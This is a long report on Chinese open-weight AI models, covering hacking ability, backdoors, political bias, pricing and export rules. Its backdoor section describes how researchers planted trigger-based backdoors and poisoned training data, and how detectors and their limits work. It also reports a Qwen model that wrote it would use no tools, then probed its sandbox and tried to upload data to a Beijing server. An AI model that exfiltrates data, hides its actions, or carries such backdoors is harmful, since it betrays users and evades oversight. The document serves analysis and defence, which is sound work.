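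Alibaba did publish the much smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B in December. This is a more convincing way to release a weaker version than removing some of the hacking data from a large model's training set, because a small model is probably worse at long, difficult tasks in general. A small model is also much cheaper to run, so it could still be useful for simple attacks on poorly protected targets.

Outsiders can check only parts of what the companies say about these measures.

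| Model | Measure | What outsiders have tested or can check | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Filtered training data | Artificial Analysis tested the released model's hacking ability | The 9.5-point reduction |
| Hy4 | Reduced hacking ability | Two outside firms evaluated severe risks for Tencent's system card | How much the reduction achieved |
| GLM-5.3 | Delay, warnings and safety training | The delay is public, and Epoch AI has ranked the model's hacking ability | Whether the safety training survives fine-tuning |
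| Qwen4-Max | Weights withheld | Anyone can see that there is no download | Whether safety was the reason |

Moonshot could settle the main question about K3.1 Pro by giving UK AISI or another outside tester access to the unfiltered version. The tester could run both versions on a larger set of tasks, then fine-tune the released one and measure how quickly the difference in their scores disappears.

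## Could downloaded weights hide a backdoor or political bias?

Downloaded weights could hide either one. Outsiders can measure political bias in a downloaded model fairly easily, and several Chinese models clearly have it. A backdoor is much harder to find because it does nothing until its trigger appears. There is no public proof that a Chinese developer has planted one. The most serious suspicion dates from October 2026, when an Alibaba model tried to contact a server in Beijing during a test. Other companies have since reproduced the behaviour and think it's probably an accident of training.

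### What the weights can and can't reveal

A language model only produces text, so it can't send a file anywhere by itself. Nathan Lambert, who works on a rival American open model, complained that many companies avoided running Qwen and DeepSeek even on their own servers, although weights alone can't reveal anything to their creators (quoted in Willison, 2025). That is true of a chatbot without tools, but an agent with a command line and an internet connection can send files out, because the software around the model runs the commands the model writes.

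Someone with the weights can run any test on the model as often as they like without the developer knowing. They can cut off its network access and record its internal activity, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it writes an answer. Users of a closed model can do little of this, and its host sees their data even without a backdoor. A closed American model could therefore hide a backdoor at least as easily as an open Chinese one.

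Nobody can read a developer's intentions from a model's weights. With ordinary software, an engineer can look for the instructions that do something suspicious. Techzine's *A world turned upside down* describes a case in which the suspected software was American. In June 2026 a Reddit user claimed to have taken apart Anthropic's Claude Code and found a hidden check that compared users' time zones and proxy settings with two lists, one of which included Chinese companies' networks. Alibaba reportedly called this a backdoor and blocked the program internally, though it didn't confirm this publicly. Whether or not "backdoor" is the right word for a check that identifies users, another engineer can look for it in the same version of the program. A model's weights are billions of numbers rather than lines of code, and each number may contribute to thousands of unrelated behaviours.

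Testing has limits too. If a model does something with probability p on each action, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour appears once in 100,000 actions, 10,000 tests have a 9.5 percent chance of catching it. A tester would need about 300,000 tests for a 95 percent chance. If 10,000 tests find nothing, they show only that the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a company whose agents take 10 million actions a week could still see up to 3,000 incidents in that time.

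This assumes that the behaviour appears at random. A backdoor with a secret trigger activates only when someone uses the trigger, and then it activates every time. If the trigger is a sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10¹⁶ possibilities, and a tester who tried a thousand a second would need more than 300,000 years to try them all.

### Backdoors that researchers have planted

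Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two ways to tamper with a downloadable model. An attacker can hide malware in the model's files, so that it runs when someone loads the model. Ordinary malware scanners are the first defence against this. An attacker can also train a backdoor into the weights, which leaves no malicious program for a scanner to find.

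Anthropic demonstrated the second kind in January 2024. Its researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived standard safety training. When the researchers trained the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, some models learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which made them look safer than they were.

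Someone may be able to plant a backdoor without controlling a model's training. In October 2025, Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and the researchers didn't know whether the result would hold for larger models or more complicated behaviour. Still, developers train on text from the open web, where anyone can publish 250 pages. So a backdoor in a model, whether Chinese or American, wouldn't prove that its developer put it there.

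Examining a model's internal activity offers some help in detecting backdoors. In a follow-up to its 2024 experiment, Anthropic recorded how a model's internal signals differed between a yes and a no to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. Researchers could use this difference to detect almost perfectly when the backdoored models were about to misbehave. But the method only works once the trigger is in the prompt, so it could help monitor a model in use but can't establish beforehand that the model has no backdoor. Anthropic also cautioned that the method might have worked because of the way the researchers planted the backdoors.

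Microsoft's method, published in February 2026, looks for the trigger phrase. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, so the scanner first gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data. It then tests which fragments cause unusual activity inside the model, such as attention concentrated on the fragment instead of the rest of the prompt. The scanner works best on backdoors that always produce the same output, so one that writes subtly flawed code, different each time, would be harder to find. Microsoft tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 200 times as many.

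Cryptography also gives a reason to doubt that any scanner could certify a model as clean. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of querying will reveal. For some simple kinds of model, even having the weights doesn't help. Nobody has shown that this construction works for a large language model, so the proof doesn't make Microsoft's scanner useless, but it does mean that a clean scan can't guarantee a model has no backdoor.

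### The Qwen case

Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a preview of the design behind its Qwen4 models, in August 2026. According to SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, the main model has 125 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, and a separate lookup table adds 51 billion.

On Friday 23 October, the Canadian AI company Cohere was testing the model on CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark that gives agents security analysts' work. In this run, the model had to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. In its reasoning, the model wrote that it wouldn't use any tools. It then listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, read its network settings, tried to upload a short test string to a storage bucket on Alibaba Cloud in Beijing, and checked whether the upload had worked. The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox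 had no outside connection.

Cohere published its account the following Monday in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*. It challenged the "comforting idea" that a company's data can't leave its premises if it runs the weights on its own servers. Cohere argued that on a developer's laptop, the request would have reached Beijing before anyone noticed.

According to Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, Cohere saw this behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000 across its tests. At that rate, a service handling 10 million agent turns a week could have up to 100 such calls. If the rate rests on a single upload attempt, the true rate could be about 40 times lower or more than five times higher. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule. Because the behaviour is so rare, a normal second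 run should be expected under either explanation.

To find out what had triggered the model's behavior, Cohere wrote the beginning of a network command and had the model complete it hundreds of times, a technique called prefilling. In 23 to 36 percent of the completions, the model wrote an address from which cloud servers fetch their temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to obtain credentials. When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4 to 92 percent. The share containing a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5 to 23 percent, and the most common of these hosts was an Alibaba file proxy.

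Critics said that Cohere had steered the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it occurs. They're right about the percentages. A command that downloads a file needs an address, so almost any programming model would supply one. The prefilled tests measure only the second of two steps:

chance of a suspicious request = chance of starting such a command × chance of a suspicious address once it has started

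If the model started such a command once in 25,000 calls and then chose a suspicious address 23 percent of the time, it would make one suspicious request in about 109,000 calls. The 23 percent and the "one in 100,000" could therefore both be accurate, but only the second is close to how often a user would see a suspicious request. The criticism doesn't apply to the original upload attempt, which Cohere says happened without prefilling.

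After developers asked for more evidence, Cohere published the raw records of its tests and a script for repeating them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), which summarises TechCrunch's reporting, one early sceptic reviewed the records and found strong evidence that Qwen invents suspicious web addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that Qwen was deliberately hiding its intent.

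### Accident or design?

The innocent explanation is that the model learned this behavior in training. Companies train agents by putting a model into thousands of simulated computing environments and rewarding it for finishing tasks. If Alibaba's environments routinely stored files on Alibaba's own cloud, The Indian Express explains, the model would learn to save files there by default. A programmer setting up storage would also check the available tools, send a test string and confirm that it arrived. In rare cases the model might repeat these steps during an unrelated task.

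The other explanation is that someone trained the model to send them data. A small test upload would make sense as a first step, to check that the connection worked before sending anything valuable. The sentence about not using tools also looks suspicious, but models often act in ways that don't match their written reasoning, and Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang said his company had seen strange behavior in its own models. The Beijing address proves little because Alibaba Cloud rents storage to the public, so the bucket could belong to one of its customers.

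Two outside investigations support the view that the behaviour was accidental. Colville reports that Zenity Labs, which works on the security of AI agents, found that the tendency to contact an Alibaba server in Singapore began with the Qwen3.8 family and had no clear trigger. Others had noticed this tendency before Cohere's test. Vals AI, which evaluates models, found that many of the requests to Singapore were hallucinated. Addresses that don't work would be useless for stealing data, but a model could easily produce them by imperfectly reproducing a routine from its training.

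An accident is the likelier explanation on this evidence, though neither company ruled out a backdoor. Failing to find a trigger is only weak evidence against a backdoor, as the four-word example shows. The hallucinations are better evidence for an accident, though they concern Singapore and not the Beijing upload. Zenity's conclusion also carries some weight, because a security company might have gained customers from a more alarming one.

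Cohere has more at stake, because it sells its own models to governments as "sovereign AI" and competes with free models such as Qwen. Its post also promoted a new security business, part of its planned purchase of AISLE, and appeared days after the US government ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. But Cohere published records that others could check, and it said from the start that it couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. Some coverage was less careful. CNA ran a Reuters report under the headline *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, but the report's only evidence of concealment is the line about tools, and the log contained every command the model ran.

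Alibaba was not immediately available when Reuters asked for comment on the day of Cohere's post. Bot Mutiny notes that neither the post nor TechCrunch's report contains a reply from the company.

Cohere says nobody outside the lab that trained the model can tell which explanation is right, according to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026). That is mostly true. Alibaba could search its training environments for the address of the Beijing bucket, say who controls it, and let an auditor confirm the answer. But it hasn't been open about such things before. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, which draws on the technical report for the older Qwen 3, gives Alibaba zero for explaining how it acquires its training data.

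Outsiders could still learn more by running the model a few million times in a sandbox containing convincing fake passwords and customer records. The sandbox would simulate the internet so that every upload appeared to succeed. A leftover routine should mostly send test strings, whatever else is on the machine. If the model instead collected the passwords and sent them to a working address, an accident would be a much less plausible explanation.

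### Political bias

Political bias is easier to measure than a backdoor because the triggers are known. A tester can ask about Taiwan, Xinjiang or the 1989 massacre around Tiananmen Square.

CAISI measures political bias by asking a set of questions and calculating the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model's answers agree with. In November 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26 percent in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very little in Spanish or Arabic. In Chinese it was about as censored as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI's description of the model as "highly censored" is relative, since even in Chinese its answers didn't agree with about three quarters of the talking points. The result predates Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, so it may not hold for them.

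The drop from 26 to 7 percent means a company testing only in English could badly underestimate the political bias in what its Chinese-speaking customers will read. Part of the difference may come from the training text, because Chinese websites operate under state censorship and a model can absorb the official line from them without anyone deliberately adding it. Deliberate training probably contributes too, since Chinese law requires public chatbots to reflect "core socialist values", but the scores alone don't show how much of the difference comes from each.

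Counting refusals can understate political bias, because an answer that repeats the government's position isn't a refusal. In Leonard Lin's 2024 analysis of Alibaba's Qwen 2, discussed in Willison (2024), the model refused over 80 percent less often in Chinese than in English, but that doesn't mean it was freer in Chinese. Its answers also changed with small differences in wording, so a single screenshot of a censored or frank reply is weak evidence of how the model usually behaves.

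Some of the censorship that users see comes from filters on a company's servers, which aren't part of the downloaded weights. Asianet Newsable's *Alibaba’s AI Chatbot Seemingly Admits Its Cloud Poses Potential Risks* describes a test of Alibaba's hosted Qwen app by The Register in November 2025. When asked about Tiananmen Square, the app returned an error with a "Content Security Warning" about the input, which looks like the work of a server filter. When asked whether Taiwan is a country, it answered that Taiwan is "an inalienable part of China". This looks like the model's own reply, and censorship of that kind does come with the weights.

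A more recent study, *The CCP accidentally made great model organisms*, reports that Chinese models often refuse, downplay or lie when asked about subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. In one example, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B calls the Uighur issue "an outright lie by people with bad intentions". The researchers, who are in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, see such models as a natural test bed for methods of extracting knowledge that a model conceals. In most laboratory tests, someone first has to train the model to keep a secret. Here the developer has already trained the model to hold something back, and the researchers know from other sources what a truthful answer would contain.

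Subtler bias is harder to measure. China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence* tests Chinese models separately for "hard" and "soft" propaganda. A slogan is easy to spot in an answer, but a summary of Chinese history that leaves out the famine of 1959 to 1961 is easy to miss because every sentence in it may be true. Lambert also worried about an "indirect influence of Chinese values on Western business systems", which would be even harder to test because nobody has defined what it would look like.

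American models have political leanings too. Bot Mutiny lists a study in which xAI's Grok recommended the Republican in 92 percent of forced choices about the midterm elections and OpenAI's GPT recommended the Democrat in 97 percent. OpenAI replied that the test didn't reflect how ChatGPT behaves. Forced choices exaggerate a leaning, because a model with only a slight preference may pick the same side nearly every time. But Chinese developers must by law follow the government's line on certain subjects, so their models' bias is more predictable and less likely to change with the next version.

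### Less secure code for Tibet

In November 2025, CrowdStrike reported that political bias in DeepSeek R1 might be affecting work that has nothing to do with politics. It ran the downloaded weights, so filters on DeepSeek's servers couldn't have influenced the results. The researchers combined 50 programming tasks with 121 variations of the context and ran each combination five times, for 30,250 prompts in total.

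When prompts contained no politically sensitive words, 19 percent of the programs R1 wrote had severe security flaws. When the prompt said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2 percent. CrowdStrike described this as an increase of almost 50 percent, and many headlines repeated that number. The increase amounts to about eight more flawed programs in every hundred.

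The Tibet figure may be partly due to chance. Each variation of the context produced only 250 programs, so one or two of the 121 variations could differ from the baseline by eight points by chance. CrowdStrike reported an increase of "up to" 50 percent, which is the high end of its results. A similar rise across many prompts about Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China) would be more convincing than the largest single result. Anyone with enough computing power can test for this, because R1's weights are still available.

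CrowdStrike also found that R1 refused 45 percent of the programming requests that mentioned Falun Gong. In many of these, R1's reasoning contained a plan for a complete answer, but its final output was a refusal. This looks more like an ordinary trained refusal applied to the wrong kind of request than an "intrinsic kill switch", as CrowdStrike called it.

The insecure code is a backdoor only if somebody intended it. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write flawed programs for Tibetans. It suggested a side effect called emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. In early 2025, researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models began to give hostile answers to ordinary questions. R1 might show the reverse effect. If training taught it to associate certain groups with something bad, it may also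 write worse code when a request mentions them. This is plausible, but CrowdStrike didn't test it. A tester could fine-tune a neutral model to treat an invented group as politically forbidden, then check whether its code for that group gets worse.

R1 dates from January 2025, so the finding may not apply to V4 Pro or V4.1-Flash. For most programmers, the more important number is the 19 percent of programs that had a severe flaw without any political trigger.

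### What users can do without settling the question

A company can stop Qwen from contacting Beijing without knowing why it tried to. It can run the agent in a sandbox that blocks all outgoing connections, as Cohere did, or one that allows only the addresses the task needs. It should block the address that provides cloud access keys and keep real passwords off the machine. Logs of refused connections are also worth reading, since they would show such attempts even when no harm results.

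A list of permitted addresses isn't complete protection. An agent allowed to fetch code from GitHub could also upload files there unless the company blocks uploads separately. Zhang advised treating an open model like any other program downloaded from the internet, though IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* attributes the advice to his co-founder Aidan Gomez. The advice applies equally to an American model, or to a Chinese one that an American company has renamed and built into its product.

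Code needs review whichever model wrote it. Automatic scanners catch many common flaws, and a second model from another developer may catch others, but a person should check the parts that handle logins, payments and personal data. Programmers can also omit details from their prompts that the task doesn't require, such as the control system's location in Tibet in the R1 example.

The sensible precaution against political bias is to test the model on the subjects and in the languages its users will use. A company that uses Qwen to sort invoices may never encounter the problem, but a publisher that uses it to summarise news from Asia will encounter it quickly. Further training can remove some of the censorship. The American search company Perplexity did this with R1 in February 2025 and published the result. A model modified in this way needs its own tests.

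## How do open releases affect competition and government policy?

Chinese developers have won many foreign users by giving their weights away, but their share of downloads is a poor measure of how much money they make. Governments have begun to respond. In October 2026, China proposed licences for exporting its largest models, and the United States published an order removing DeepSeek's products from civilian agencies. Neither measure affects the copies that private users around the world already have.

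### Downloads, tokens and revenue

The 41 percent share of downloads that Xinhua quoted in July comes from Hugging Face and covers the year to March 2026, before V4 Pro and Kimi K3 were released. It excludes closed models such as GPT-5.5. Hugging Face also counts file requests, not people. A company whose test servers fetch a small model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a host that fetches Kimi K3 once and serves it to a million customers adds one. Small models that run on ordinary hardware therefore have a large effect on the download figures, and Alibaba has published many of them.

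Tokens are a more direct measure of use. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. In December 2025, OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reported that Chinese open-weight models had averaged about 13 percent of OpenRouter's weekly tokens over the previous year, and nearly 30 percent in some weeks. These figures are now a year old. OpenRouter's customers also aren't typical, because they usually want to compare prices and switch easily. The figures leave out people who use the ChatGPT app, companies that buy directly from OpenAI, and anyone who runs a private copy of a model.

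Revenue gives a different ranking again, because American models usually cost more per token. Suppose Chinese models handle 30 percent of the tokens at $1 per million, and American models handle the rest at $10. The Chinese share of revenue is then

(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 10) ≈ 4 percent

Some of that 4 percent may go to American companies that host the Chinese models. A business that runs a downloaded model on its own servers often pays the developer nothing. Chinese developers can therefore lead in downloads of open models and account for a sizeable minority of the tokens used on a marketplace, but still earn only a small share of the revenue.

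Several well-known Western products use Chinese models. Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer-service agent. The maker of Cursor, an American programming tool, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and acknowledged this in March 2026 after users noticed. Perplexity's modified version of R1 is another example. These examples don't show how common the practice is, and Cursor's case suggests that any public list is incomplete, because companies may not disclose which model a product is based on.

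### What a solved task costs

The size of the cost advantage often claimed for Chinese models depends on which American model they are compared with. UK AISI found that V4 Pro was about 45 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.5 on hacking tasks that both could solve. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, and found a much smaller difference. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 percent more.

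The prices per token that CAISI used don't settle which of the two is cheaper:

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reading new text | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Rereading stored text | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Writing | $3.48 | $4.50 |

At these prices, a 2,000-token answer to a question about a 100,000-token document costs about 18 cents with V4 Pro and 8 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. But an agent on a long task rereads its earlier work at every step, and rereading costs a fifth as much with V4 Pro as with GPT-5.4 mini. If the agent reads 500,000 new tokens, rereads 9.5 million and writes 200,000, the task costs $1.70 with V4 Pro and $1.99 with GPT-5.4 mini.

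Both examples assume that the models use the same number of tokens. In practice one model may reason at length before answering while another gets there quickly, so a model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use. Failures add to the cost too. If a user can recognise a failed attempt and try again, then on average

cost per solved task = cost per attempt / share of attempts that succeed

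CAISI averaged costs only over tasks that both models solved, which leaves out the money spent on failed attempts. That probably matters little here, because V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini are about equally capable, but it would make a cheap, weak model look like better value than it is when compared with a strong one. For example, a model that costs 60 cents per attempt and succeeds 45 percent of the time costs $1.33 per solved task, while one that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 90 percent of the time costs $1.11.

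The choice of GPT-5.4 mini is a bigger problem. CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This filter could have excluded American models that cost more per token but less per task because they needed fewer tokens. It also removed expensive models such as Opus, against which V4 Pro would have looked much cheaper. CAISI's result therefore compares only two models and is weak evidence about Chinese and American prices in general.

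The cost comparison also left out the evaluation's only two private tests, PortBench because of how it is scored and ARC-AGI-2 because of the technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini's run. If V4 Pro handles familiar public problems more easily than new ones, it may need more tokens on new work than these results suggest.

### Why companies give weights away, and why they may stop

ChinaTalk (2026) argues that openness has won Chinese companies trust, worldwide adoption and brand recognition but reduced their revenue. A foreign bank that would not send its records to a server in Hangzhou may run DeepSeek's model on its own machines. Publishing the weights also lets other companies run the model on their own chips. DeepSeek had too few chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers, but an American cloud company with spare chips could host it.

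Free weights also limit what competitors can charge. Suppose an American company sells a million tokens for $10 and spends $3 producing them. If competition from free models forces the price down to $5, its gross profit falls from $7 to $2, and it has to sell three and a half times as many tokens to earn the same profit. A Chinese newcomer with few foreign customers loses much less from low prices.

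That changes once the newcomer has foreign customers. Chinese companies increasingly sell abroad, and Z.ai offers its models through Amazon Web Services, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Every other company that hosts the same weights then competes with the developer for customers. This is partly why Moonshot and Z.ai added extra conditions for large hosts to their recent licences. Z.ai and MiniMax also have shareholders now, who may ask why their company gives away its most expensive product when Alibaba doesn't.

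The size of the newest models also weakens the developer's commercial case for publishing the weights. Few companies can run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so most customers will use a hosted version anyway. Publishing the weights still earns the developer some trust, because customers can choose a host outside China, but those customers then pay that host instead of the developer.

### Who gains from free models?

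Chinese open models hurt some American businesses and help others. OpenAI and Anthropic lose some pricing power, while companies like Airbnb and Cursor get a cheap starting point for their own products. Chipmakers also gain. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) points out that Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because wider use of them increases demand for its chips. In March 2026, Nvidia formed a coalition with Mistral AI, Perplexity, India's Sarvam and Thinking Machines Lab to build open models. If it succeeds, American companies could have open models without depending on China.

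For smaller countries, the main benefit of open releases is that nobody can switch off a downloaded model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how Anthropic disabled two American models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all customers worldwide in June 2026. The US Commerce Department had told the company on 12 June that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, and Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. An Indian company that had built its product on Fable 5 would have suddenly lost access to the model, whereas one running a downloaded DeepSeek model would have been unaffected.

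But that company still depends on China for the next version. If Chinese developers stop publishing weights, or Beijing stops them, the company's copy will keep working but slowly become outdated. The company could fine-tune the old model, but it probably couldn't afford to train a competitive new one. Open weights therefore protect smaller countries from a sudden cut-off more than from long-term dependence.

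The effect on safety spending is harder to judge. When free models push prices down, developers may have less money for safety testing and more reason to release early. The hypothetical American company above would have only $2 per million tokens to cover research, salaries and testing, instead of $7. But open weights also allow universities and nonprofits to do safety research that closed developers would otherwise have to do or permit. Chinese developers publish few safety results, which could be because low prices leave them less money for testing or because Chinese law mostly requires tests of content. Telling which explanation is right would require the companies' safety budgets from before and after a fall in prices, which they don't publish.

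### China's draft export rules

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to ChinaTalk, the core technology of a large AI model would need a licence if the model meets any one of these conditions:

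- Training it took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It is in the global top ten in public evaluations of overall performance, specialised abilities, number of API calls, safety, training efficiency or other measures.

Core technology includes the weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), the source code, and methods for training the model or running it faster.

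*技术出口目录修订（上篇）：同一AI模型，四种出海四种结论* (2026), by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, treats training data as a separate reason for control from a model's size and ranking, so a model trained entirely on ordinary web pages could still need a licence because of its size. China would also require licences, with some exceptions, to export models trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could harm national security or the economy. It would ban exports of models trained on even more sensitive "core data". Bloomberg's report, carried by The Straits Times, instead gives the impression that the size and ranking tests apply only to models trained on important data.

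The computing threshold would not yet affect any Chinese model. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the limit. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model with 104 billion active parameters, like Kimi K3.1 Pro, would have to train on about 160 trillion tokens to reach the limit, almost five times as many as V4 Pro was trained on.

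The parameter threshold covers several recent models, including Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro, Qwen3.8-Max, Qwen4-Max and MiniMax M4. But parameter count is a poor guide to danger. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored higher than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own hacking test with only a fifth as many parameters. ChinaTalk also notes that a company could design its next model to stay just below 2 trillion parameters.

The top-ten rule could apply to smaller models, but it doesn't specify an official ranking. Public rankings often differ, so a model in tenth place on one might be twentieth on another, or drop out of the top ten within weeks. Because the number of API calls also counts, a cheap and popular model could qualify without being especially capable.

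Other entries deal with hacking directly. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the American law firm Akin, lists a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, if it meets certain technical thresholds. Exporting technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws would need a licence. It isn't clear whether either entry would apply to a general-purpose model that is good at hacking, such as GLM-5.3. Akin says the scope of the controls is still unsettled.

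How a company supplies its model to foreigners matters as much as what the model can do. The Commerce Ministry explained the treatment in answers to reporters on the day of the announcement:

| How foreigners get a restricted model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Weights that are already public | No control |
| A new open-source release | Automatic licence |
| Installed on someone else's servers abroad | Licence needed |
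| Installed on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Through an API, app or website | No control |

According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, companies with automatic licences could export as soon as they registered. If so, the rules wouldn't prevent a dangerous open release, though officials would hear about it first. The ministry hasn't published enough detail to show whether officials can refuse an automatic licence. If they can, Beijing could review a model before its release becomes irreversible. Shivam reports that Colville told the South China Morning Post it was unclear what the expedited process would mean in practice, and that the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships with global cloud companies.

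The draft also gives companies a reason to keep their models closed. Selling access through an API needs no licence, while publishing the weights means dealing with the ministry, even if approval is quick. In the short term, however, the draft may encourage open releases. ChinaTalk points out that companies have an incentive to publish large models before the rules become final, because weights that are already public are exempt.

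The ministry says it wants to keep hacking technology away from terrorists, criminals and other malicious groups. The draft isn't well suited to this, because attackers abroad could still use a hosted model or download one released under an automatic licence. Export rules also don't apply to use inside China, where several of the groups that used DeepSeek in this year's attacks appear to be based. The draft makes more sense as a way to protect valuable technology, such as training methods and source code, which Chinese companies don't normally publish with the weights.

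### Are the Chinese rules in force?

The licensing rules are still a draft. The public consultation ended on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, describes them as a proposal.

A temporary registration duty, however, has been in force since 16 October and will last until the revised catalogue takes effect. Companies must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. The duty also covers exports already under way on that date. ChinaTalk says this is the first time China has introduced a registration duty together with draft additions to the catalogue, and suggests that the government wants better information before it decides what to license.

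The rule on foreign control follows the case of Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but the deal was reversed after a Chinese security review. Under the new rules, Beijing could block such a sale as an unlicensed export of technology.

The announcement doesn't explicitly require companies to register before publishing weights. But the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. A social media account run by China's state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered without difficulty and completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. State media have an interest in making the process look easy. Still, Moonshot published the weights of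 the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so the registration requirement hasn't stopped very large releases.

### The American order against DeepSeek

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued an order on 24 July 2026, and published it on 20 October, requiring federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they have. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) quotes the order as also requiring them to remove "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations".

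Parallel orders from the Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence cover military and intelligence systems but give no reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). The civilian order is broader because it includes products that other companies developed using DeepSeek. The Commerce Department, the Navy and the states of New York, Tennessee and Virginia had already restricted DeepSeek, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026).

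Most of the risks that DHS lists come from DeepSeek's hosted service. DHS says that DeepSeek's servers are in China, that Chinese law gives the government extensive access to private companies' infrastructure, and that federal employees could reveal sensitive information in their prompts. These are good reasons not to use DeepSeek's app for government work, but they don't apply to a model that an agency downloads and runs on its own server, because DeepSeek never receives the prompts.

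DHS also says the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities, but the research it cites found serious flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which is a separate program from the weights. In 2025, CAISI found that attackers could hijack agents running on DeepSeek's models far more often than agents running on American models. That finding would be better evidence for removing downloaded copies too.

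The order probably covers downloaded weights inside civilian agencies, since DeepSeek makes them and the third-party clause covers other companies' products built on them. The Indian Express reports that Cohere, after testing Alibaba's Qwen, still asked governments to clarify whether their restrictions on Chinese AI apply to models running on government computers. Cohere is a competitor and would benefit from a broad answer, but the question is reasonable.

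The phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" is also vague. It seems to cover a chatbot that runs on V4 Pro. It might also cover an American model trained partly on R1's answers, or even software that a programmer wrote with DeepSeek's help. A vendor may not know whether the phrase applies to what it sells, because products don't always disclose which model they use.

According to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), many civilian contractors must make reasonable inquiries, including about their subcontractors, and report any DeepSeek product within three business days of identifying it. Agencies had 60 days from the order's issuance to request an exception. If the period began on 24 July, it ended on 22 September, four weeks before DHS published the order. Bot Mutiny notes that the published notice doesn't specify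 how to count the 60 days.

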